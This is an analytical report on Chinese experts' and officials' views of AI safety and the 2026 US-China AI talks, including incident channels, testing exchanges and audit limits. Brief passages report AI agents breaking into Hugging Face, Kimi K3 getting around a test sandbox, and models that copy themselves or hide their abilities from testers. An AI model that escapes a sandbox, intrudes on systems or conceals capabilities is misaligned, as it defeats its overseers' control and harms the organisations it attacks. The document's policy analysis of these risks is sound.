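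Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group puts more weight on ambition. She says leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech, and she sees Xi's prominent treatment of it as a subtle but meaningful change. When Chinese models lagged, she says, decision-makers could treat the dangers of the most capable models as remote. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

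The timing fits her argument but does not prove it, because fear of escaping models would have grown at the same time. A government has more reason to worry about such models when its own companies can build them.

Other observers saw mostly a contest with Washington. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. An analyst quoted in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) sees it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, Thome (2026) also treats the event as a pitch for a non-Western order, though she notes that little was known about how WAICO would work.

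Ambition explains the guest list and the training places very well, but it is a less convincing explanation of what Xi says at home. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it is going wrong. In his 2018 letter to the first Shanghai conference, Xi wrote only of "new issues" in areas such as law, jobs and ethics. He had little need to impress foreigners in the July speech to his own scientists, or in a Politburo session closed to outsiders.

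Xi is therefore probably worried about AI and also wants to lead its governance. These motives can support each other for a while, since warning about the danger makes a country look like a responsible leader. They would conflict if a safety rule delayed Chinese models or made them less attractive abroad. Schaefer notes that Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI despite the growing risks of releasing powerful models.

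She also predicted that the speech would lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. If Xi's warning was more than diplomacy, Chinese developers should eventually face tighter requirements. So far the results are mixed, since the planned standard for AI agents would be mandatory but TC260's new framework is not.

### Did the experts supply any of Xi's words?

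Several of Xi's phrases have earlier sources, but few lead clearly to the experts who talk to foreigners.

| Xi's wording | Earlier use | Link to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI "always under human control" | Xue Lan's committee, 2021; Xi's Initiative, 2023 | Fairly strong, though the idea is very general |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Politburo session, April 2025 | Possible, but emergency planners are at least as likely |
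| "Inherent and secondary risks" | A similar division in TC260's framework, 2024 | Plausible, through the people who draft standards |
| "Loss of control" | Chinese scientists, TC260 and the May 2026 policy on agents | Plausible, but by several possible routes |
| Aligning "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards" | WAICO's founding agreement | Weak, since this is diplomats' language |

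The phrase about inherent and secondary risks is more technical than the rest. It resembles TC260's division between flaws in the technology and risks in its use. A speechwriter looking for approved terms would probably have started with documents like TC260's. If so, experts influenced Xi's language more by helping to write domestic guidance, which ministries then passed upwards, than by signing international statements.

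Zheng Nanning is an obvious candidate for the source of "loss of control" in Xi's speech, since he had briefed the Politburo and shared the fear. But by July 2026 Xi's staff could also have found the term in a policy issued by three government bodies. CAICT's November 2025 report is a less likely source of any urgency, since it gave the danger a fairly low priority.

The wording about strategies, rules and standards came from a different part of the system. It appears in WAICO's agreement and, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, in a text on AI from leaders of that organization, a regional group that includes China and Russia. Foreign ministry drafters often reuse agreed phrases and probably did so here.

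The chair's statement, which officials could make more detailed than the president's speech, may show the scientists' influence. In it, officials called for countries to work together against terrorists and criminal gangs that misuse AI, and to set up emergency mechanisms "on a global scale". Three months earlier, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and their foreign colleagues had made the same threat the main subject of their London declaration. But governments have cooperated against terrorism for decades, so officials may have come to the idea on their own.

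## What Chinese scholars proposed for the 2026 talks with Washington

Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, and met again in the United States in late September. Around the time of the two summits, several Chinese foreign policy scholars published proposals for the talks. They were open to the two countries exchanging definitions, testing methods and warnings about accidents. Some also wanted to add detail to the 2024 nuclear statement or ban certain kinds of cyberattack. But none appears to have proposed limiting what frontier models can do, and the scholar who wrote most about inspections mostly opposed them.

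These proposals are worth reading closely because officials said little about the talks. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off". But China's announcement in May gave no details of what the talks would cover, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### Tests, contact points and forbidden attacks

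Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, made the most practical proposals. According to CISS, she is also vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that the foreign ministry consults on AI.

In her first essay of the season, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao mostly urged Washington to stop treating all of AI as a race. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived, she called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested four narrower projects, as listed by AI Safety in China: exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises based on hypothetical AI accidents, work on shared terms, and a way to communicate about real incidents.

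Xiao (2026) gave a fuller plan in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in the American magazine Foreign Policy a few weeks before the September summit. She sorted AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, as the International AI Safety Report does.

She thinks the two governments are most likely to reach early agreement on AI misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. They could decide which kinds of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, with anything not listed still allowed. One entry might forbid using AI agents to shut down a hospital's computers. Fu Ying had endorsed a similar idea for AI weapons that would put nuclear power plants and dams off limits.

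A list that covered only criminals would change little for Beijing, because governments already want to stop criminals from attacking hospitals, but one that also bound the two governments' own hackers would be a real restriction. Xiao does not make clear whether the list would cover government hackers. She discusses the idea under misuse by non-state groups, but she also mentions confidence-building measures, which are normally promises between governments.

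For malfunctions, she wants a joint technical working group to meet regularly and compare how each country evaluates models, what testing it expects before release, and how it classifies risks. She also wants each government to name emergency contact points, because she fears one country could mistake the other's accident for an attack.

Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and stopped payments at an American bank. American officials might have only an hour to judge whether China had done it on purpose. A call to the right person in Beijing could help only if that person knew what had happened. Xiao points out that companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. The contact in Beijing would therefore need a quick way to reach the company's engineers.

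At the September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Xiao deserves little of the credit, since Brookings analysts had recommended something similar before the May summit, as Fudan University noted at the time.

Her requests of Washington are modest. She asks it to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks, tone down the language of rivalry, and let scientists meet without worrying that doing so will make future travel harder. She does not insist that Washington lift its chip controls first, and she does not discuss how either country would check the other's claims.

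Xiao also criticises her own government, which many Chinese experts avoid doing in front of foreigners. She writes that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the talks, and that this leaves Americans to propose many of the topics. This suggests she was trying to influence Beijing as well as speak for it.

The Chinese translation on CISS's website, which the centre labels as for reference only, softens one of her opening remarks. In English she calls it "remarkable" that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks on AI, while the translation has her saying only that the gap has drawn the world's attention. The translation also uses the single word *anquan* for "AI safety and security".

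### Adding detail to the nuclear promise

Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao focused on human control over nuclear weapons, the one specific limit that Beijing had already accepted. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) proposes that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to make the same commitment, and then promote the principle at the United Nations. Sun thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peacemaker makes this a good moment.

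Sun also wants to make the promise more detailed. Experts would divide nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts into steps and ask what AI could do wrong at each one. This would extend the 2024 statement beyond the final decision. Sun says it is crucial for the two countries to find red lines that both can accept, but he does not propose specific rules. A rule for the early-warning step, for instance, might require an officer to confirm a report of incoming missiles with a second source.

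Sun goes further than his government. China abstained on the UN's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, and he is asking it to discuss many of the same issues with its main rival. But he also advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues", and it seems hard to study nuclear command step by step without talking to the armed forces. He seems to want scholars and retired officers to begin the work in Track 2 talks. Those would be easier to arrange, but retired officers could not commit either military to anything.

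Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar suggestion in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (2026), recommending official consultations on AI in nuclear command and on biosecurity. Zhao would separate basic research, commercial uses and sensitive military uses, and proceed in "modular" fashion. Presumably, a dispute over military drones would then not have to stop talks about dangerous viruses.

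### What Cai Cuihong would not accept

Cai Cuihong, also at Fudan, where she is deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), set out the clearest conditions in *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026). The state-run China Daily published the article in English on 14 May, the day Xi and Trump held their talks, so she presumably expected foreigners to read it.

She suggests that China and the United States could compare how they classify risks, report accidents, red-team models and detect deepfakes. China could also support shared terms and compatible formats for test results. She is open to discussing loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command.

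Her refusals are just as specific:

- China will not accept rules for assessing risk, reviewing technology or judging compliance that the United States has written alone.
- It cannot treat one country's own test results as an international standard.
- Safety evaluation must not become a pretext for "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters".
- AI security must not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talented people.
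- A few technological powers must not turn AI governance into a closed club.

Cai's objection to American rules leaves room for rules that both countries write. She had some reason to worry, because around the time of the summit US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and spread them around the world, according to CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

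That analysis also describes a recent case of American testing that Beijing disliked. Under rules from January 2026, certain Nvidia chips had to pass through the United States for testing before they could go to China, and the US government took a share of the revenue. The testing requirement made people in China worry that someone might tamper with the chips or install a backdoor. Washington had reportedly approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, but by late May Nvidia had delivered none of the chips.

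The research assistants conclude that chips are the most "readily verifiable test" of each side's sincerity in the AI talks. An American negotiator who regards chip controls and safety as separate subjects would find it hard to start there.

Cai's position on audits is the most relevant to whether China would let outsiders check its compliance. The Venice signatories wanted independent auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Under Cai's terms, foreign testers could still question a model, give it tools in a sealed environment and watch what it does. They might catch it copying itself or attacking another computer. But they would find it harder to detect a model that hides its abilities, because that often requires examining or retraining the model. They also could not confirm that a developer had followed TC260's recommendation to keep weapons data out of the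 training material.

Anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models, however, so auditing them would reveal nothing secret. Foreigners already test such models without asking permission. *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (Jiang, 2026) reports that one of Cai's colleagues heard experts cite the results at side events of the conference in February. Jiang adds that some Chinese developers had released models without publishing any safety evaluations, which put the Chinese side at a disadvantage in the debate. That gives Chinese experts a selfish reason to support more transparency, even if they oppose foreign audits.

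Cai's refusal would therefore matter most for training data and closed models. It could matter more if Beijing uses its new export controls to keep the most capable models inside China.

Training data is also sensitive because sharing it with American auditors might give Washington the evidence it needs to sanction Chinese AI companies. The White House has accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. According to Xiao, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

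American companies would probably turn away Chinese auditors too, for similar reasons. Chinese institutions already distrust American models. Xiao mentions that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba forbade its staff to use Claude. Cai's terms are a serious obstacle to verification, but they do not show that China is less willing than the United States to open its models to a rival. Her word "pretext" might leave room for audits that both countries agreed on and that applied equally to both, though she does not propose any.

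### AI and "constructive strategic stability"

The paper with the closest connection to the state came from CICIR, which South China Morning Post's *China report lists top 5 global risks* (2024) describes as affiliated with China's top intelligence agency. CICIR's American studies institute published *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) in Chinese on 13 May, the day Trump arrived. The researchers wrote that relations had entered a "strategic stalemate" and proposed "constructive strategic stability" as the way to manage it. Xi used the same phrase with Trump the next day, as Shi points out in *How China and the US can coexist peacefully*. Trump endorsed it, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026).

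CICIR's researchers more likely knew what Xi was going to say than influenced it. An institute so close to the intelligence service would be unlikely to publish its own formula for the relationship on the first day of a state visit without clearance. The paper is therefore better evidence of how officials think than of how much experts influence them.

According to AI Safety in China, the researchers warn that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, among others. They cite the International AI Safety Report and use Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI is advancing. They also argue that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules.

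The summary doesn't mention any specific limit, test or inspection that CICIR would accept. "Stability" could also mean something different in Beijing than in Washington. In January 2024 CICIR warned that American restrictions on China's access to AI were helping to create an "intelligence gap" that could make a military crisis more likely. If its researchers still think so, they may see looser export controls as part of a safer relationship, while many Americans believe the controls make them safer.

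CICIR's view that only two countries can lead is also hard to reconcile with what the university scholars say. Sun denies that he wants a "G2", in which the two powers would run the world together, and Cai wants developing countries to help make the rules. Beijing has so far pursued both approaches.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, four months before the May summit, Zhao Hai of CASS said governments should resume discussions on "how to regulate AI" and warned that the technology could threaten humanity's common security (Zhao Huanxin, 2026, *Panelists*). He did not say what the regulations should forbid.

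Zhao was clearer about his complaints. In the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Graham Allison at Davos*, he complains that Trump wants to dominate AI, that Americans think only in zero-sum terms, and that nobody in Washington has offered a concrete agenda for cooperation. According to the World Economic Forum's *Zhao Hai*, he writes for China Daily and often appears on the state broadcaster's international channel, so he is used to explaining China to foreigners. His remarks show that a scholar at a major state institute could publicly favour regulation by both governments, but they reveal little about which rules he would accept.

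### Self-reliance first

Other Chinese writers drew a different lesson from the same events, most directly Li Yan, who runs the president's office at CICIR. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because people might misuse its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It instead gave access to a selected group that included the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) calls this an "exclusive AI club" and an attempt to preserve America's lead.

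Li has a reasonable point. If a model can find weaknesses in software used worldwide, those with access to the model can repair their own systems first while everyone else remains exposed. Those with access could also use the weaknesses to attack others. China has no independent way to confirm that the model is too dangerous to share, so it has to rely on an American company's claim.

But releasing the model to everyone would help criminals as well as defenders. A better answer to Li's worry might be to share the flaws the model finds without sharing the model. Xiao's plan comes close to this, since she wants the two countries to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities.

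Li concludes that China must develop "independent and controllable" technology, and treats this as a fundamental national interest. Li also sees a chance for China to prove that its system governs AI better than the West's. In the article, Li supports international cooperation in general terms but proposes no limit or standard that would apply to China. Three weeks earlier, Li's colleagues at CICIR had used the same model to argue that China and the United States must manage AI's risks together.

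Chinese experts can be suspicious of the United States and still fear AI. A CICIR expert also named Li Yan, who heads its technology and cyber security institute and is probably a different person, sharply criticized American strategy in a 2025 interview. AI Safety in China reports that she also warned of losing control over AI systems that teach themselves, and of great powers misjudging each other.

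Some scholars writing mainly for Chinese readers also put competition at the centre. *China’s AI Strategy* (Di, 2025), originally written for a journal at Renmin University in Beijing, frames the subject as strategic competition with the United States. Yan Xuetong, a well-known Tsinghua scholar of international relations, thinks the two countries may compete for dominance in AI while also writing rules to restrain the contest. In *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan (2026) expects intense rivalry but a low risk of direct war.

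Gao Fei of China Foreign Affairs University, which trains diplomats, credits Chinese strength for Washington's willingness to talk. According to Tracking People's Daily's *Gao Fei on Building a China-US Relationship* (2026), Gao argues that China resisted American pressure until Washington saw that containment does not work. An official who agrees may be happy to talk but see little reason to make concessions, believing that China got the talks by refusing to yield.

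In June, the Party's own People's Daily Online (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately obstructing cooperation. But the experts it interviewed called AI a shared asset of humanity and wanted the two countries to work together.

The CISS collection that includes Xiao's and Sun's essays also has a more pessimistic chapter by Qi Haotian, who nonetheless supports dialogue. He writes that neither country is willing or likely to give up an advantage in military AI on its own initiative (Xiao and colleagues), and he calls this a classic zero-sum contest. If he is right, Sun's plan would work only for limits that require both armies to give up similar advantages.

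None of these writers tells Beijing to stay away from the talks. They disagree with Xiao and Sun mainly about whether to worry first about the technology itself or about being shut out of it. The difference on inspections may be small. A government that followed Li's advice would build its own models and reject rules made in America, and Cai, who favours cooperation, also rejects those rules.

| Author | Institution and main readers | Would accept | Objections and conditions |
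|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | CISS; American policy readers | Comparing tests; contact points for incidents; voluntary lists of forbidden cyber activities | No new sanctions just before talks; less talk of rivalry |
| Sun | CISS; foreign readers, later Chinese ones | A wider and more detailed nuclear promise; shared ways to grade risks | Considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic |
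| Cai | Fudan; foreign readers of China Daily | Shared terms and test formats; incident reporting; talks on nuclear red lines | No rules set by Washington alone; no intrusive audits of weights, training data or engineering |
| CICIR | State think tank; Chinese readers | Joint leadership on AI risks | Placed within a broader plan for stable relations |
| Zhao Hai | CASS; the Davos audience | Official talks on regulating AI | Objects to American zero-sum thinking |
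| Li | CICIR; foreign readers | International cooperation in general | Self-reliance first; opposes "exclusive" access to the strongest models |

### Why the friendly voices are easier to find

These authors cannot be treated as a fair sample of the establishment, because most of them wrote or spoke in English for foreigners. According to China-US Focus' *AI Safety*, Xiao's and Sun's essays appeared on 11 May on an English-language website about relations between the two countries. Cai wrote for China's main English newspaper. Of the six in the table, only the CICIR team published first in Chinese.

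In the week of a state visit, editors want ideas that might help it succeed, and a state newspaper is unlikely to publish an article arguing that Xi should not trust his guest. A critic of cooperation might wait until the visit is over, or write for an internal report that foreigners never see.

Translators then make a further selection. Concordia AI looks for Chinese experts who discuss AI safety, and says that they do not speak for the government. But the points it picks can differ from those a speaker emphasised. For example, its newsletter reports that Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at Munich in February, while CISS's summary of her thoughts on the conference barely mentioned technology. MIRI went further and collected only promising statements.

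Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 20 of 100 Chinese experts want to agree on AI limits with the United States and 80 do not. If a quarter of the supporters publish in English around a summit, but only one in 40 of the others does, foreign readers will find five supporters and two others. About 70% of the experts they find will be supporters, compared with 20% of the whole group.

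Nor are the supporters fully independent of one another, since Xiao and Sun work on the same CISS project.

CISS also published the collection in Chinese in June, so Xiao and Sun were at least willing to make their case to readers at home (CISS). A bigger gap in the evidence is the position of the armed forces. Experts from China's National Defense University joined a CISS forum on AI and international security in January, according to CGAIG (2026), so military specialists do take part in these discussions. But any limit on nuclear command or AI weapons would apply to the armed forces, and essays by civilian scholars are a poor guide to whether military commanders would agree.

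The same bias toward sounding accommodating makes the refusals in these texts more informative than the offers. Cai was writing for foreigners on the day of a friendly summit and had good reason to sound accommodating, but she still ruled out intrusive audits of model weights and training data. Officials in the security ministries, whose job is to guard against espionage, are unlikely to offer more.

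## What Beijing and Washington agreed in 2026

Xi and Trump met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents, much as Chinese scholars had recommended. But Washington wanted both too, and neither government publicly accepted a specific limit on what AI models may do. Only the American side has reported the year's most restrictive promise, that humans must take part in major military decisions.

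### The May and September summits

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not formally announced the talks by then, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed them in interviews. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. Trump, who was less sure, told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

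The first exchange took place in New York in September, during trade talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a Xinhua report, confirmed that the teams had discussed AI but gave no details. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* (Yeni Şafak), he also named subjects for later talks, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

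The state visit of 23 to 25 September produced the year's firmest result. The two governments published nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Officials evidently negotiated the wording together, so neither side can easily deny having agreed to it.

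Beijing and Washington disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House said they had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The dispute is trivial, but it suggests that the White House may describe something as agreed when Beijing has merely declined to object.

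Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave reporters a fuller Chinese account. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and wanted the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". The second remark was probably a complaint about American chip controls.

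The presidents sounded further apart than their officials. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always stay under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to setting boundaries. It may have been, but Xi has used the phrase since 2023 and has never attached a specific boundary to it. Roytburg hears an echo of speeches to the UN Security Council the day before, but that is unlikely, because Xi was using the phrase years before those speeches.

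Four days later a reporter asked Guo whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told a dinner audience in New York that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before companies release them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No published account shows that this exchange has happened. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), Xie called for stable relations and more cooperation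 on trade and technology, but did not endorse Bessent's plan for testing.

Exchanging test methods would be useful even without any limits. If laboratories in both countries used the same test of whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, each government could understand the other's results. But the governments would still have to decide whether to share the results and what score should stop a company from releasing a model. Bessent did not mention either question.

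Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, at the White House, he promised "joint guardrails", which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes as a change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. The state-run Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) attributes the promise to Trump and adds no confirmation from Beijing.

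Bessent went much further on 20 November, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to conventional war, where armed forces have far more use for AI.

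But neither government put the agreement in writing, VOA reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

Bessent may have turned Xi's usual phrase about human control into a military promise, which the argument over "super intelligence" makes plausible. Xi may instead have agreed in private and preferred not to announce a restriction on his own armed forces. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that day that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", so they were able to publish an agreed text on weapons. Until Beijing confirms the understanding on military AI, it is weak evidence of what China would accept.

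| Meeting | Both governments reported | Only China reported | Only the United States reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders discussed AI and the two countries would hold talks (Washington only informally at first) | A formal announcement of the talks | Talks would cover keeping powerful models from non-state groups |
| New York, September | A first exchange on AI | No details | An American proposal for notifying each other of incidents |
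| Washington, September | A dialogue, another exchange by November and an incident channel | Countries should not "guard against each other" | An agreement to say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | The leaders discussed AI risks | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions |

### Who leads the talks

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments hold the AI talks within their regular trade consultations. He Lifeng, a vice premier, leads for China, and Bessent leads for the United States.

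This is a change from the 2024 Geneva meeting. According to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, supported by the science ministry, the planning agency, the CAC and the industry ministry. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side.

He Lifeng is better placed to make a deal work than the diplomats were, because a vice premier has authority over the agencies that regulate AI and the foreign ministry does not. But he and Bessent also negotiate over tariffs and farm purchases. Either could hold back on AI to get something else, and a trade dispute could interrupt talks about dangerous viruses. Fudan's Zhao Minghao had proposed separate "modules" for AI, and his reason applies here too.

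The change may also leave some of the best-known experts further from the negotiations. The Tsinghua centres of Fu Ying and Xue Lan have their clearest ties to the foreign ministry, which no longer leads the talks, though it still explains them to reporters. The centres' staff may also advise He's team, but there is no public record of it.

The two governments confirmed that the next round would take place on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. It is unclear whether it did, and no result seems to have become public by early December. The governments may have met without announcing it, or postponed the round. They may also regard the Shenzhen summit as the exchange they had promised for November, which is how The Korea Times understood the September text.

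Xi and Trump are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, according to AsiaOne, so they may have little time for AI.

### What counts as an incident, and who picks up the phone

The two governments promised a channel for "incidents" without publicly defining the word. An Axios reporter noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count.

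In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a private company. Washington might not have had to report the attack if only threats to national security count, as in Bessent's description of the American proposal, but it would have had to if any escape from a test counts.

China would face the same choice. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test sandbox in Britain, where people outside China could see it. Under a narrow definition, China could have kept quiet if this had happened in a Beijing laboratory and harmed nobody. American testers would then have missed a useful warning about a model that anyone can download.

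It is also unclear who would answer. In mid-November the mechanism was still not working, and contact depended largely on senior officials speaking directly, according to a Reuters report summarised in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That might be enough for a problem that develops over a week, but it could be too slow when officials have an hour to find out from a company's engineers whether its AI agent broke into a foreign network by accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline could help in such cases, but says it is unclear how either government would prove that it was not attacking on purpose.

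The two countries' armed forces hold separate talks. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officers from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstandings, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If an AI system caused two warships to collide, the incident could fall under the AI safety channel, the military talks or both. The governments have not publicly explained how the two would work together.

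"Minimum guardrails" is even vaguer. Trump admitted that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance. The phrase could mean a joint ban on AI systems that help design biological weapons, which would be a red line in the scientists' sense, or only that each country will keep testing its own models in its own way.

Bessent's military understanding has a similar gap. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough. A commander who approved an operation and then left a swarm of drones to choose 400 targets would have been "involved" without judging any of the targets. That would probably be too little human control to meet the American experts' 2024 definition of "meaningful".

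### The nearest thing to a Chinese agenda

In her essay before the September summit, Xiao Qian of CISS had complained that Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda for the talks. An article published after that summit goes some way towards supplying one. It is by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, and is reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The writer had spoken to someone connected with the Chinese negotiating team, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to work on specific problems in November. The article lists three aims:

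- Discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- Settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that does not report.
- Give China a full part in discussions of AI, and bring in more countries.

The second aim goes beyond the September text. If a government had to report an escaped model within, say, 24 hours and faced a penalty for hiding it, using the channel would become mandatory. Agreeing to this would be a concession for China, since some of the incidents would embarrass Chinese companies or reveal what their models can do. It would therefore meet the second standard for receptiveness, which is accepting specific rules that bind China too.

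But the article is a commentator's account of what the talks could cover, and Chinese officials have not published such an offer. The article also doesn't propose a way to discover incidents that the other government has concealed, and a reporting rule would be hard to enforce without one.

### Did the scholars get what they asked for?

Several of the year's outcomes and plans resemble proposals that Chinese scholars had made, but American officials wanted each of them as well.

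| Outcome or plan | Similar Chinese proposal | American interest |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Xiao: emergency contact points | The White House wanted a channel before the May summit; Bessent said the US proposed notification in September |
| Exchange of testing methods (planned) | Xiao and Cai: compare evaluations | Bessent announced the plan |
| Talks on misuse by non-state groups | Xiao: start with criminals and terrorists | Bessent named this aim in May |
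| Humans in major military decisions (American account only) | Sun: extend and add detail to the nuclear promise | Bessent called it a major achievement |

The incident channel is the closest match, but the timing makes it less likely that the scholars produced it. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from the week of the May summit, describes quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both capitals. On the Sunday before the trip, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to create such a channel. Two days later, Xiao published her list of four projects, which included a way to communicate about real incidents.

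She may have had the idea long before, and may have suggested it to Chinese officials in private, but Washington would have proposed it to Beijing either way. American AI companies were asking for something similar. In September, Amodei and Sam Altman both urged the UN Security Council to support fast sharing of information about incidents, according to Roytburg.

The scholars' influence would be easier to see if Beijing had pressed for something they wanted and Washington did not. The published outcomes contain no example. They leave out Xiao's voluntary lists of forbidden cyber activities, her exercises based on hypothetical accidents, and Sun Chenghao's plan to examine nuclear command step by step. Cai Cuihong's rejection of intrusive audits did not come up publicly either, because nobody is known to have asked for audits.

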